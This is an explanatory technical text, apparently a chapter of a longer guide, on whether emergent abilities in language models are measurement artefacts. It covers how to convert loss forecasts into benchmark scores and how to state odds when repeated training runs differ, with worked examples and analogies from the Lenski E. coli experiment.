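A more serious challenge comes from experiments in which even the continuous measure stays flat and then moves. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against the model's loss at that checkpoint instead of its size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

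On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects), C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of math word problems). No model scored better than guessing on these four until its loss fell to about 2.2. The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the delay, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how hard the questions are.

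They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but this improvement can be misleading. Suppose there are four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not, which averages 1.5. One that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores

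(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Lower scores are better, so the second model looks twice as good, but neither does better than guessing. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and their models did not score that low before the threshold. They suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves have the same flaw. They infer from the size of the values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four rescored tasks.

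The loss on correct answers can mislead in the same way. On an addition problem, a model that has learned only that a number comes next might narrow its guess from 50,000 equally likely tokens to 1,000 equally likely numbers. Its loss would fall from 10.8 to 6.9, even though it hadn't learned to add. The early improvement that Wei and colleagues found on their six tasks may therefore not have been progress on the skills being tested.

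Du and colleagues make a good case that measurement alone did not create the threshold on the two exams. But after the threshold, scores climb gradually as the loss falls, so the results are better evidence that improvement starts suddenly than that the full ability arrives suddenly. They applied continuous measures only to the two exams, not to the word problems. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to their data and their way of dividing text into tokens, so another developer cannot use it directly.

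They also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion weights, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none scored much above guessing on the four late benchmarks. A forecaster with only those results would have seen flat scores and no sign of where they would start to rise.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found sharper changes in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained small transformers on ten tasks with exact solutions, such as adding two 16-digit binary numbers, and measured the loss on the answer. Every digit was a separate token, so the measure gave partial credit. As they increased the computation, the loss on six of the tasks fell slowly and then quickly. On addition it hardly moved at first, then dropped almost to zero. The same happened within single training runs, and when they kept the network's size fixed and increased only the data. In these networks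 p itself jumps, and raising it to the power k only makes the jump steeper.

Naidu and colleagues trained each network on one task, whereas a language model learns addition from examples scattered among trillions of tokens. Their results show that learning can be abrupt under a fair measure, but they don't show how common this is in large models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and from one model size to the next, and includes experiments on pre-trained language models.

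### A smooth curve found afterwards is not a forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues took jumps that other researchers had reported and looked for measures that made them disappear. This is a fair way to test whether a jump depends on the measure, but it does not show that someone with only the small models could have predicted the large model's score. With dozens of measures to choose from, a researcher who has seen all the results can often find one that gives the result they want, whether a smooth curve or a jump.

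Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

A forecaster has to choose the continuous measure first, fit its trend on small models, convert the result into the score that users care about, and write down a range before anyone tests the large model. The conversion can magnify errors. If the forecaster expects p to be between 0.75 and 0.85, accuracy could be from 24 to 44 per cent on five-token answers and from 0.32 to 3.88 per cent on 20-token answers, a twelvefold difference. Even a smooth trend can therefore be too imprecise for predicting when the score will rise. OpenAI wrote down its programming forecast for GPT-4 in advance, but the forecast covered only problems that the small models could sometimes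 solve.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a similar test of the mirage explanation. Researchers would fit the trend in a model's confidence before the jump, use it to predict the model size at which the score should rise, and compare that with the size at which it does. A break in the continuous measure itself would count against the explanation. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of warning signs for not scoring forecasts stated in advance.

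### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree, but over less than they did in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported jumps, because others appear in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during training. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works. Krakauer and colleagues would not call even a real change "emergence" unless it allowed a simpler description of the system.

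New papers still support both views. *Finite Certificates* predicts that jumps under exact-match scoring will generally become gradual when researchers rescore the results. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those measures describe a model's text in general, so they are of little use for predicting when a model will learn a specific task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

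Whether a jump is real has to be judged task by task. All-or-nothing scoring probably explains much of why GPT-3's addition seemed to improve suddenly, although the gaps between model sizes are too wide to be sure. It does not explain the late start of improvement on MMLU that Du and colleagues found, or the sudden drops in loss in Naidu and colleagues' small networks.

### Checks to make before calling a jump real

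1. **Rescore the same answers with a continuous measure.** For a long answer, count the correct tokens. For a multiple-choice question, use the probability of the correct option relative to the others, and work out what a model that knows nothing would score. Only improvement beyond that level counts.
2. **Enlarge the test set.** A score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3 per cent, and zero on 10,000 questions with up to about 0.03 per cent. If the small models turn out to have low but rising accuracy, the ability did not appear from nothing.
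3. **Add intermediate model sizes.** A steep line between two distant points may hide a gradual rise. The models should share the same data and design, and the tester should keep the prompts the same, because asking only the larger models to work step by step could look like an effect of size. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends repeating the comparison with different prompts, in case the jump depends on one wording.
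4. **Repeat the training with other seeds.** If only some runs of a given size learn the task, a single failure at one size and a single success at the next can look like a threshold. In practice, the cost limits this check to the smaller models.

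## Converting a loss forecast into a test score

Developers can often forecast a planned model's loss closely, but most people want to know what the model will score on a particular test. The usual method is to forecast the loss on the test's correct answers and then convert that loss into a score. The conversion adds its own errors and can turn a small error in the loss into a large error in the score.

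### The two steps, with an example

1. For each small model, measure the task loss, which is the average of −ln p over the benchmark's questions, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Fit a curve to the way this loss falls as computation grows, and extend it to the planned model.
2. Take a set of finished models, plot each one's accuracy against its task loss, and fit an S-shaped curve. Read off the accuracy at the loss from step 1.

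A common choice for the second curve is

accuracy = a + (b − a)/(1 + e^(k(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ is the task loss, a is the score from guessing, b is the highest score the curve allows, ℓ₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between a and b, and k sets the steepness of the curve.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team trains small models with up to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and finds that their task loss follows

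ℓ = 0.5 + 0.8(C/10²⁰)^(−0.15)

The planned model will use 10²² operations, 100 times as many. Since 100^(−0.15) is about 0.50, its forecast loss is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.90. The test has four options per question, so a is 0.25. If b is 0.95, k is 10 and ℓ₀ is 0.9, the forecast score is 0.25 + 0.70/2, or 60 per cent.

The table shows what happens if the loss forecast is off by 0.05, for this model and for two others elsewhere on the curve.

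| Forecast loss | Score if the true loss is 0.05 higher | Forecast score | Score if the true loss is 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 25.8% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| 0.90 | 51.4% | 60.0% | 68.6% |
| 0.60 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.9% |

At the midpoint, the slope of the curve is k(b − a)/4, which is 1.75 here, so an error of 0.01 in the forecast loss changes the predicted score by about 1.75 percentage points. Near the bottom of the curve, the same error hardly changes the score. Forecasts are therefore least precise for a model partway through learning a task.

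The second step can go wrong even if the loss forecast is perfect. Suppose the true curve has k = 8 and ℓ₀ = 0.8. The small models all have losses of 1.3 or more, and in that range this curve differs from the earlier one by only about a tenth of a percentage point. To measure a score of 26 per cent with a standard error that small, the team would need nearly 200,000 questions. Yet at a loss of 0.90 this curve gives 47 per cent instead of 60. Because forecasters cannot tell from the small models' scores which curve is right, they often add larger, older models to the second step.

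### Forecasts for large models

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used a model ladder, a series of small models that vary in size and length of training, to forecast how two larger models would score on eight tasks. One had 7 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion weights and was trained on 5 trillion. The first step of their method used the number of weights and the number of tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does. On four tasks, the forecasts for both models came within 2 percentage points of the actual score. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points.

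The researchers found that the measures for those four tasks also varied a good deal between neighbouring checkpoints near the end of training. Even the best formula would therefore leave some error, because the measured values depend on when training stops. They also found that a ladder with fewer models took less compute but gave worse forecasts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, describes a forecast over a much longer range. Meta's researchers fitted a straight line relating training computation to the loss on correct answers, using small models that each made the best use of their computation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the test score, adding the older Llama 2 models, which had used more computation. They tested the method on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast covered about four orders of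 magnitude in computation and slightly underestimated the flagship model's score.

Adding Llama 2 helped determine the upper part of the curve, but Meta had trained those models on a different mix of data and with a different tokenizer. The forecast depended on loss and accuracy being related in the same way in both generations. The good result suggests that they were for ARC Challenge, but one benchmark cannot show whether this holds in general.

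The open-source project Marin trained its Delphi suite of models with one recipe, using from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, the team published a forecast of the largest model's final loss before it knew the result. The forecast came within 0.2 per cent and used 300 times less computation than training that model. The team also made two-step forecasts for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, with an S-shaped curve fitted to models from other developers. But the description does not report how accurate these score forecasts were, and it calls only the loss forecast pre-registered.

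*Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the loss of Delphi's seven largest runs from 81 smaller ones. The Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by 0.018 on average, and a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues' by 0.149. Errors of those sizes in the task loss would shift the score in the worked example by about 3 and 22 percentage points. The best method had an average error of 0.009, but its error rose from 0.005 for runs with 10²¹ operations to 0.032 for the run with 10²³.

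### Using published models instead of new training runs

Few organisations can afford to train a ladder of models of increasing size. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) instead used about 100 publicly available models. They came from many developers and differed widely in how much ability they had gained from the same amount of training computation, so a single curve relating computation to score would not fit them all.

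Ruan's solution was to put an intermediate variable between the two. Models that do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few combined measures can summarise most of the differences between them. With a single measure S, the relationships are

S = ν + θ log C

ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)) = wS + b

The second line is an S-shaped curve written in another form. Each family of models has its own constants ν and θ, which describe how efficiently it turns computation into ability. The constants w and b describe the task and are the same for every family. A forecaster can therefore estimate w and b using models from all families, and then needs only enough models from one family to estimate its ν and θ.

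With this method, Ruan found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves predictable from weaker models. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks. This is useful when agent tests are expensive, but it is easier than forecasting before training, because GPT-4 already had benchmark scores. For a model that does not exist yet, the forecaster also has to predict S, and any error in S carries over to the predicted score.

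*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training public models on test tasks can make their scores look more predictable while mixing in changes over time. If newer models were trained on a benchmark's tasks and older ones were not, part of the apparent effect of computation reflects when the models were made.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) develops a similar approach with 12 benchmarks and model families including Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5. It treats skills as hidden variables that depend on a model's size and how much data it was trained on. To forecast a score, it repeatedly draws plausible values for the unknown constants and simulates a result from each draw. The spread of these results gives a range, which is more useful than a single number on the steep part of the curve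 if the new model resembles the ones used in the fit.

### Why wrong options make scores hard to predict

The task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The three researchers who proposed the mirage explanation in 2023 and others later studied how much this matters in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). In their example, a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options share the rest equally, each gets 0.2 and the model is right. If one wrong option gets the remaining 0.6, the model is wrong. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases.

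As a model gets larger, it can give the correct answer more probability and yet start getting the question wrong. Language models spread their probability over all possible text, so the options in a multiple-choice question may at first receive very little of it. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 0.02 and the three wrong ones less than 0.01 each. A larger model has learned which answers sound plausible, and gives the correct option 0.10 but one of the wrong ones 0.20. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.9 to 2.3, but the larger model chooses the wrong option.

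Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training computation. On ARC Challenge, when the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, that share fell to about 40 per cent. It fell further when they counted only whether the model chose the correct option. Using the Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

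They suggest also forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. In their data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together as computation increased, which is some reason to think that wrong options follow trends too. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They do not know whether anyone can fit such trends accurately enough to extend them.

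Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out when averaged over a whole test. They are right in the sense that a model loses a mark when a wrong option overtakes the correct one, and no other question has to make up for it. But their correlations are for individual questions, and a forecaster usually needs only the total score. The total can stay on a smooth curve if models with the same loss get about the same share of questions wrong. The ladder came within 2 points on four tasks, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

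### How many tasks follow a regular pattern

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports forecasts for a model with 6.9 billion weights, including its average score over 17 of the study's 46 tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used the same study's results to plot scores on each task separately against the loss on general text. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent.

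On some of the other 28 tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, scores showed no trend, or one that noise nearly hid. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply.

Small changes in the set-up also altered the conclusions. To compare models trained on different data, researchers need to measure their loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two public datasets, C4, which is a collection of web pages, and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better for a given loss on C4. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

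They also compared their results with another research project's on ten tasks that both had used. On three tasks, the trends clearly differed between the projects. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details such as the network's design and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, one project's results showed no trend over its models' narrow range of losses, but the trend was visible over the other project's wider range.

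Lourie and colleagues' figure of 39 per cent counts a task as predictable only if a straight line fitted its scores after a simple transformation of the loss. Tasks whose scores stay flat and then rise did not qualify, although the two-step procedure uses an S-shaped curve for that pattern. The study also used the loss on general text rather than on each task's correct answers. The figure therefore does not mean that forecasts fail on the other 61 per cent of tasks, and is better read as a warning to check that a trend exists before assuming one. Lourie and colleagues add that both projects might share flaws, and that better techniques may make such forecasts reliable.

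### Why some forecasts succeed

Part of the difference comes from what people chose to forecast. An average over 17 tasks is usually easier to predict than any one of them. Forecasters who report a few predictable benchmarks will also have a better record than those who try to forecast all 46 on a list. The Llama 3 forecast for ARC Challenge is little evidence of how well forecasts work for tasks on which larger models score worse.

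The small models also can't determine the curve relating loss to score if they all score close to guessing or all have nearly the same loss. The forecast of the 17-task average included a run with 1.4 billion weights specifically to improve the score predictions.

Keeping the pre-training data fixed is probably the most useful condition for converting a loss forecast into a test score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that models with the same pre-training loss have similar abilities if they were pre-trained on the same data, even if they differ in size, settings, design or tokenization. That explains why a ladder of small models built for one planned model can work while a comparison between training collections gives contradictory answers. But developers often run small experiments to choose new data, and they may then need to refit the relationship between loss and score.

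When the training recipe is fixed, some forecasters skip the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to training computation. This avoids carrying errors from the loss forecast into the accuracy forecast, but it requires small models that already score above chance.

### New methods for tasks that small models fail

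On a hard test, every affordable model may score close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made tests easier by a controlled amount. They gave models part of the solution and measured how scores rose as they revealed more. In one version, they showed a worked solution with some of its words blanked out. Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near zero on GSM8K's word problems until they reached 10²² operations. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7 per cent.

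Larger hints had much the same effect as more computation. The researchers could therefore fit one S-shaped curve to both:

accuracy = L + (A − L)/(1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is now the logarithm of computation, H is the size of the hint, and L and A are the lower and upper limits. The forecast also cannot fall below a set floor. Small models' scores with hints determine the curve's shape, and setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

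The most accurate version used a second model, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, as a teacher. The teacher was given the full solution, and H set how strongly its preferences influenced each token of the answer. Using Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, this method predicted the largest model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 points, although that model had used 1,000 times more computation. A curve fitted directly to the small models' ordinary scores gave a prediction that was 13 points too low.

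Random seeds had a large effect on the forecasts' accuracy. The forecasts missed by 3.3 points on average when the researchers averaged several runs at most levels of computation, and by 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each level. A developer who trains one small model of each size could mistake random variation between seeds for the trend.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested families of models that developers had already fine-tuned. For Qwen2.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition, a direct fit to the two smallest models predicted a score near 100 per cent for the version with 32 billion weights, which scored 12. Hints reduced the error from 88 points to 3. Across all the families and tests they reported, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

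These improvements are impressive, but the baseline was weak. The researchers compared hints with a direct fit to accuracy, which is almost certain to fail when the scores contain no trend, rather than with the two-step procedure. The large models already existed, so nobody registered these forecasts before training. The method also needs worked solutions, which many tests of open-ended work do not have.

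Other new methods use results from a run already under way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the loss with measures chosen to follow the test score more closely. For one model with 7 billion weights, the typical error on ARC Challenge was 0.02, compared with 0.07 for an S-shaped curve based on the loss. Both methods could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but forecasts made before any training are based on less information.

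### What later training, tools and reasoning change

Most of these forecasts are for base models, but people mostly use models that developers have trained further. This later training can greatly change test scores, as it did for Olmo in mathematics.

Tools can change which skill a task requires. A model adding two long numbers unaided has to get every digit right, but with a calculator it only has to copy the numbers and ask for their sum. A forecast that uses the loss on the answer's digits would then be based on the wrong skill.

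A test score also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Suppose a forecast correctly gives a model a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Some of these gains may be predictable. Ruan used the observational method to forecast how much models gain from reasoning step by step, and from answering several times and taking the most common answer. The method can forecast such gains only for techniques that people have already tried on weaker models.

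The finished model can also score lower than the forecast for its base model. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered some scores in other subjects. To forecast the finished model's score, a developer can give every model on the ladder the same later training and tools, then fit the final scores. This costs more, and it works only if the small models respond to that training as the large one does.

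*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the highest score developers have reached after further training, for a given amount of pre-training computation. This limit stayed fairly stable over time on most tasks but kept rising in mathematics. A mathematics forecast that assumes today's training methods may therefore be too low by the time the planned model is ready.

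## Stating odds when the same recipe gives different abilities

A curve fitted to small models predicts a single score for a planned model. That is enough if a second run of the same recipe would give about the same result, as it would for the loss. But some abilities appear in one run and not in the next, so a forecaster has to state the odds that they will appear. Biologists have seen the same thing in an experiment that began in 1988.

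### Twelve populations from one ancestor

The American biologist Richard Lenski started the experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, genetically identical apart from a harmless marker in half of them. Blount describes the routine in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011). Each day researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample that can be revived years later, so the experiment amounts to twelve runs of one recipe with saved checkpoints.

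One feature of these runs is very predictable. Researchers measure fitness by letting two strains compete in a flask and dividing one strain's growth rate by the other's. Relative to the ancestor, average fitness w after t generations follows

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

which gives 1.70 at generation 50,000. Researchers had fitted this curve to the first 50,000 generations, and it implied a further gain of 1.7 per cent by generation 60,000. A rival formula with an upper limit implied 0.5 per cent. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, measured an average gain of 2.7 per cent in nine of the populations. The gap between 1.7 and 2.7 was small enough to be due to chance, and the nine populations differed only slightly in fitness.

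They left out the other three populations because the standard contest no longer worked for them. One of the three had begun to feed on citrate. The liquid the bacteria grow in contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot take citrate into the cell when oxygen is present. In January 2003 a researcher noticed that this population's flask was unusually cloudy. Contamination had caused every earlier case of cloudiness, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, and tests showed that the bacteria were growing on citrate. They had first acquired the ability shortly before generation 31,500. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the other eleven populations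 had it after 70,000 generations.

One success in twelve runs suggests odds of about 8 per cent, but with so few runs the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 38 per cent.

### Replaying the run from frozen samples

There were two possible explanations for why citrate use evolved so late and in only one population. It may have required a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time. Or it may have required other mutations first, in which case the odds would depend on a population's history. To find out which, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to rerun evolution from different points.

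The history of this population had raised its odds of producing citrate users. Blount found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria from the first 15,000 generations. Later bacteria produced them significantly more often, though still very rarely. If one rare mutation were the whole explanation, old and recent samples would have been equally likely to produce them.

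Later work explained some of this history. The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which switched on an unused gene for transporting citrate. This was useful partly because an earlier mutation had improved the bacteria's ability to live on acetate, a waste product of glucose. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the population also had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition subsided.

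A forecaster in 1988 could have tested trillions of the ancestor's cells without finding any sign of the ability. The same test on bacteria from late in the run could have shown that they could now evolve it. A forecaster may therefore need to revise the initial odds partway through a run, even if nobody changes the recipe.

Researchers can't use this experiment to estimate odds for AI training, because networks do not mutate or compete with one another. But they can study the same question by training many networks from one recipe.

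### Networks with equal test scores and different methods

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the BERT language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the answer. On new sentences similar to those in training, the models scored almost the same, between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

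They then tested the models on pairs where a common shortcut fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will conclude that it does. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 models. Researchers sorted them by whether their weights lay in the same valley of the loss, and got almost the same two groups as when they sorted by accuracy on such pairs. When weights diverge early in training, it makes little difference to many test scores, but here the divergence was associated with a difference in method.

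Researchers, including D'Amour and colleagues, call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of several solutions a run will find. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many low points that training is equally likely to reach, so small accidents determine where a run ends up.

All the models failed, however, on pairs with a passive verb, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where none of the 100 got more than 4 per cent right. Anyone who had tested a few of them could have confidently forecast that the rest would fail too.

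### Two clusters of runs on long addition

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked whether variation between runs could explain the jumps people see as models grow. They trained small transformers on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. To make the task learnable, they marked each digit's position and had the networks write answers starting with the units digit. They used 200 seeds for each network size, varying depth in one series and width in another.

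The smallest networks all failed on the longer sums. At three layers, or at the second-smallest width, a group of highly successful runs suddenly appeared alongside the failures. Results that form two separate clusters like this are called bimodal. As the networks grew further, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

The most common score, by contrast, jumped, because the typical run scores low while failures are in the majority and high once successes outnumber them. Most studies train one model of each size, so they are likely to see a jump even though the odds have changed only a little. When Zhao and colleagues followed individual seeds across sizes, some series rose steadily, while others stayed flat and then rose sharply. Using the same seed does not make a series more consistent, because the starting weights it produces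 for a large network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a small one.

Zhao and colleagues still infer a threshold from the experiment, interpreting the size at which successful runs suddenly appear as the smallest at which a network can learn the task at all. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

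They also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two clusters. For each sum, they took the loss on the answer token the network predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. This measure has no cut-off, and it changes smoothly if the loss on every token does. The runs still formed two clusters, so the scoring rule did not create them in this task.

### The same split in pre-trained language models

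Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues repeated only part of the process. They took models from the published Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the half-billion-weight version.

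When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. That is worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the models didn't give valid answers. When the questions made up 10 per cent, the runs split into a cluster scoring near zero and another scoring 25 per cent or higher. Above 20 per cent of the mixture, all 80 runs scored around or above the level of guessing. The version with 1.5 billion weights did so reliably when the questions made up only 10 per cent.

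The loss on the exam answers was also bimodal at the 10 per cent mixture, and a statistical test indicated that this was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). But the training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth hump. A forecaster could have predicted any run's training loss closely without knowing which cluster the run would end up in.

The clusters differed mostly in their ability to answer in the right format, and many of the successful runs did no better than guessing on the questions themselves. The runs also shared nearly all their pre-trained weights, so they do not show how often repeating pre-training in full would succeed. The evidence for the larger version is thinner, because an appendix gives only 20 runs per mixture.

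### Abilities that appear at random moments

Repeated pre-training runs exist for smaller models. The Pythia family includes ten runs with different seeds at each of several sizes, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the runs at five of these sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, to find when each run acquired certain simple abilities.

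One test was to continue a repeated sequence. After the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should give 9. The researchers counted the ability as present from the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely choice. Some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training. On average, larger models learned earlier. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

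Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and for each token, a head assigns a weight to each earlier token. An attention pattern is sparse if only a few of those tokens get much weight. To continue the sequence, one head has to attend to the previous token and another to the token that should be copied. These heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump and concentrated it on the right tokens afterwards.

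To test whether the new patterns caused the jump, the researchers used a technique called patching:

1. Run the prompt through the first checkpoint that has the ability and record where each head directs its attention.
2. Run the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, but force one head to use the recorded pattern. Measure how much the probability of the correct token rises.
3. Repeat this for every head, then force the patterns of the 16 most effective heads at once.

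With the new attention patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance, so the rest of the network was largely ready and lacked only those patterns. In the largest model, the most effective heads for different prompts of the same kind overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that a run learns a partly general method. The jump still came at different times for different prompts, so an average over many prompts would rise less abruptly than the probability on a single one.

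Baherwani and colleagues then built tasks in which they knew the right pattern. In one, the network received a row of bits, and each output had to show whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. A one-layer network could learn this for 16 bits. With 32 bits, networks almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 updates unless the pattern was one of the simplest. But when the researchers nudged the heads towards the right bits, learning was smooth and almost immediate. Longer inputs made the right bits harder to find, even when the rule stayed the same, because there were more positions to search.

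This could explain why larger models succeed more often. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so extra heads increase the chance that one finds the pattern. If each head had a 2 per cent chance, a made-up figure, and the heads were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.98^H for H heads, or 15 per cent for 8 heads and 73 per cent for 64. Adding heads did help in their experiments, but adding layers made the task with bits harder, so the total number of weights is not always a good guide to the odds.

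### What one run of each size can show

Suppose that the odds of learning some skill are 0.1 for a small model, 0.4 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. A developer trains one model of each size. The chance that the first two fail and the third succeeds is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432

The table gives the chance of every possible series.

| Small | Medium | Large | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | succeeds | 43.2% |
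| fails | succeeds | succeeds | 28.8% |
| fails | fails | fails | 10.8% |
| fails | succeeds | fails | 7.2% |
| succeeds | fails | succeeds | 4.8% |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 3.2% |
| succeeds | fails | fails | 1.2% |
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | 0.8% |

The first two rows show that 72 per cent of developers would see a clean threshold, although they would disagree about where it was. Another 14 per cent would see the skill disappear at some point as the model grew. The odds themselves rise steadily, with no threshold or drop.

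A developer who knew the odds at the two smaller sizes could have forecast the third. The ratio of successes to failures is 1 to 9 for the small model and 2 to 3 for the medium one, which is six times higher. If the next step in size multiplies the ratio by six again, it becomes 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of success. This method applies the S-shaped curve used for test scores to the odds of success.

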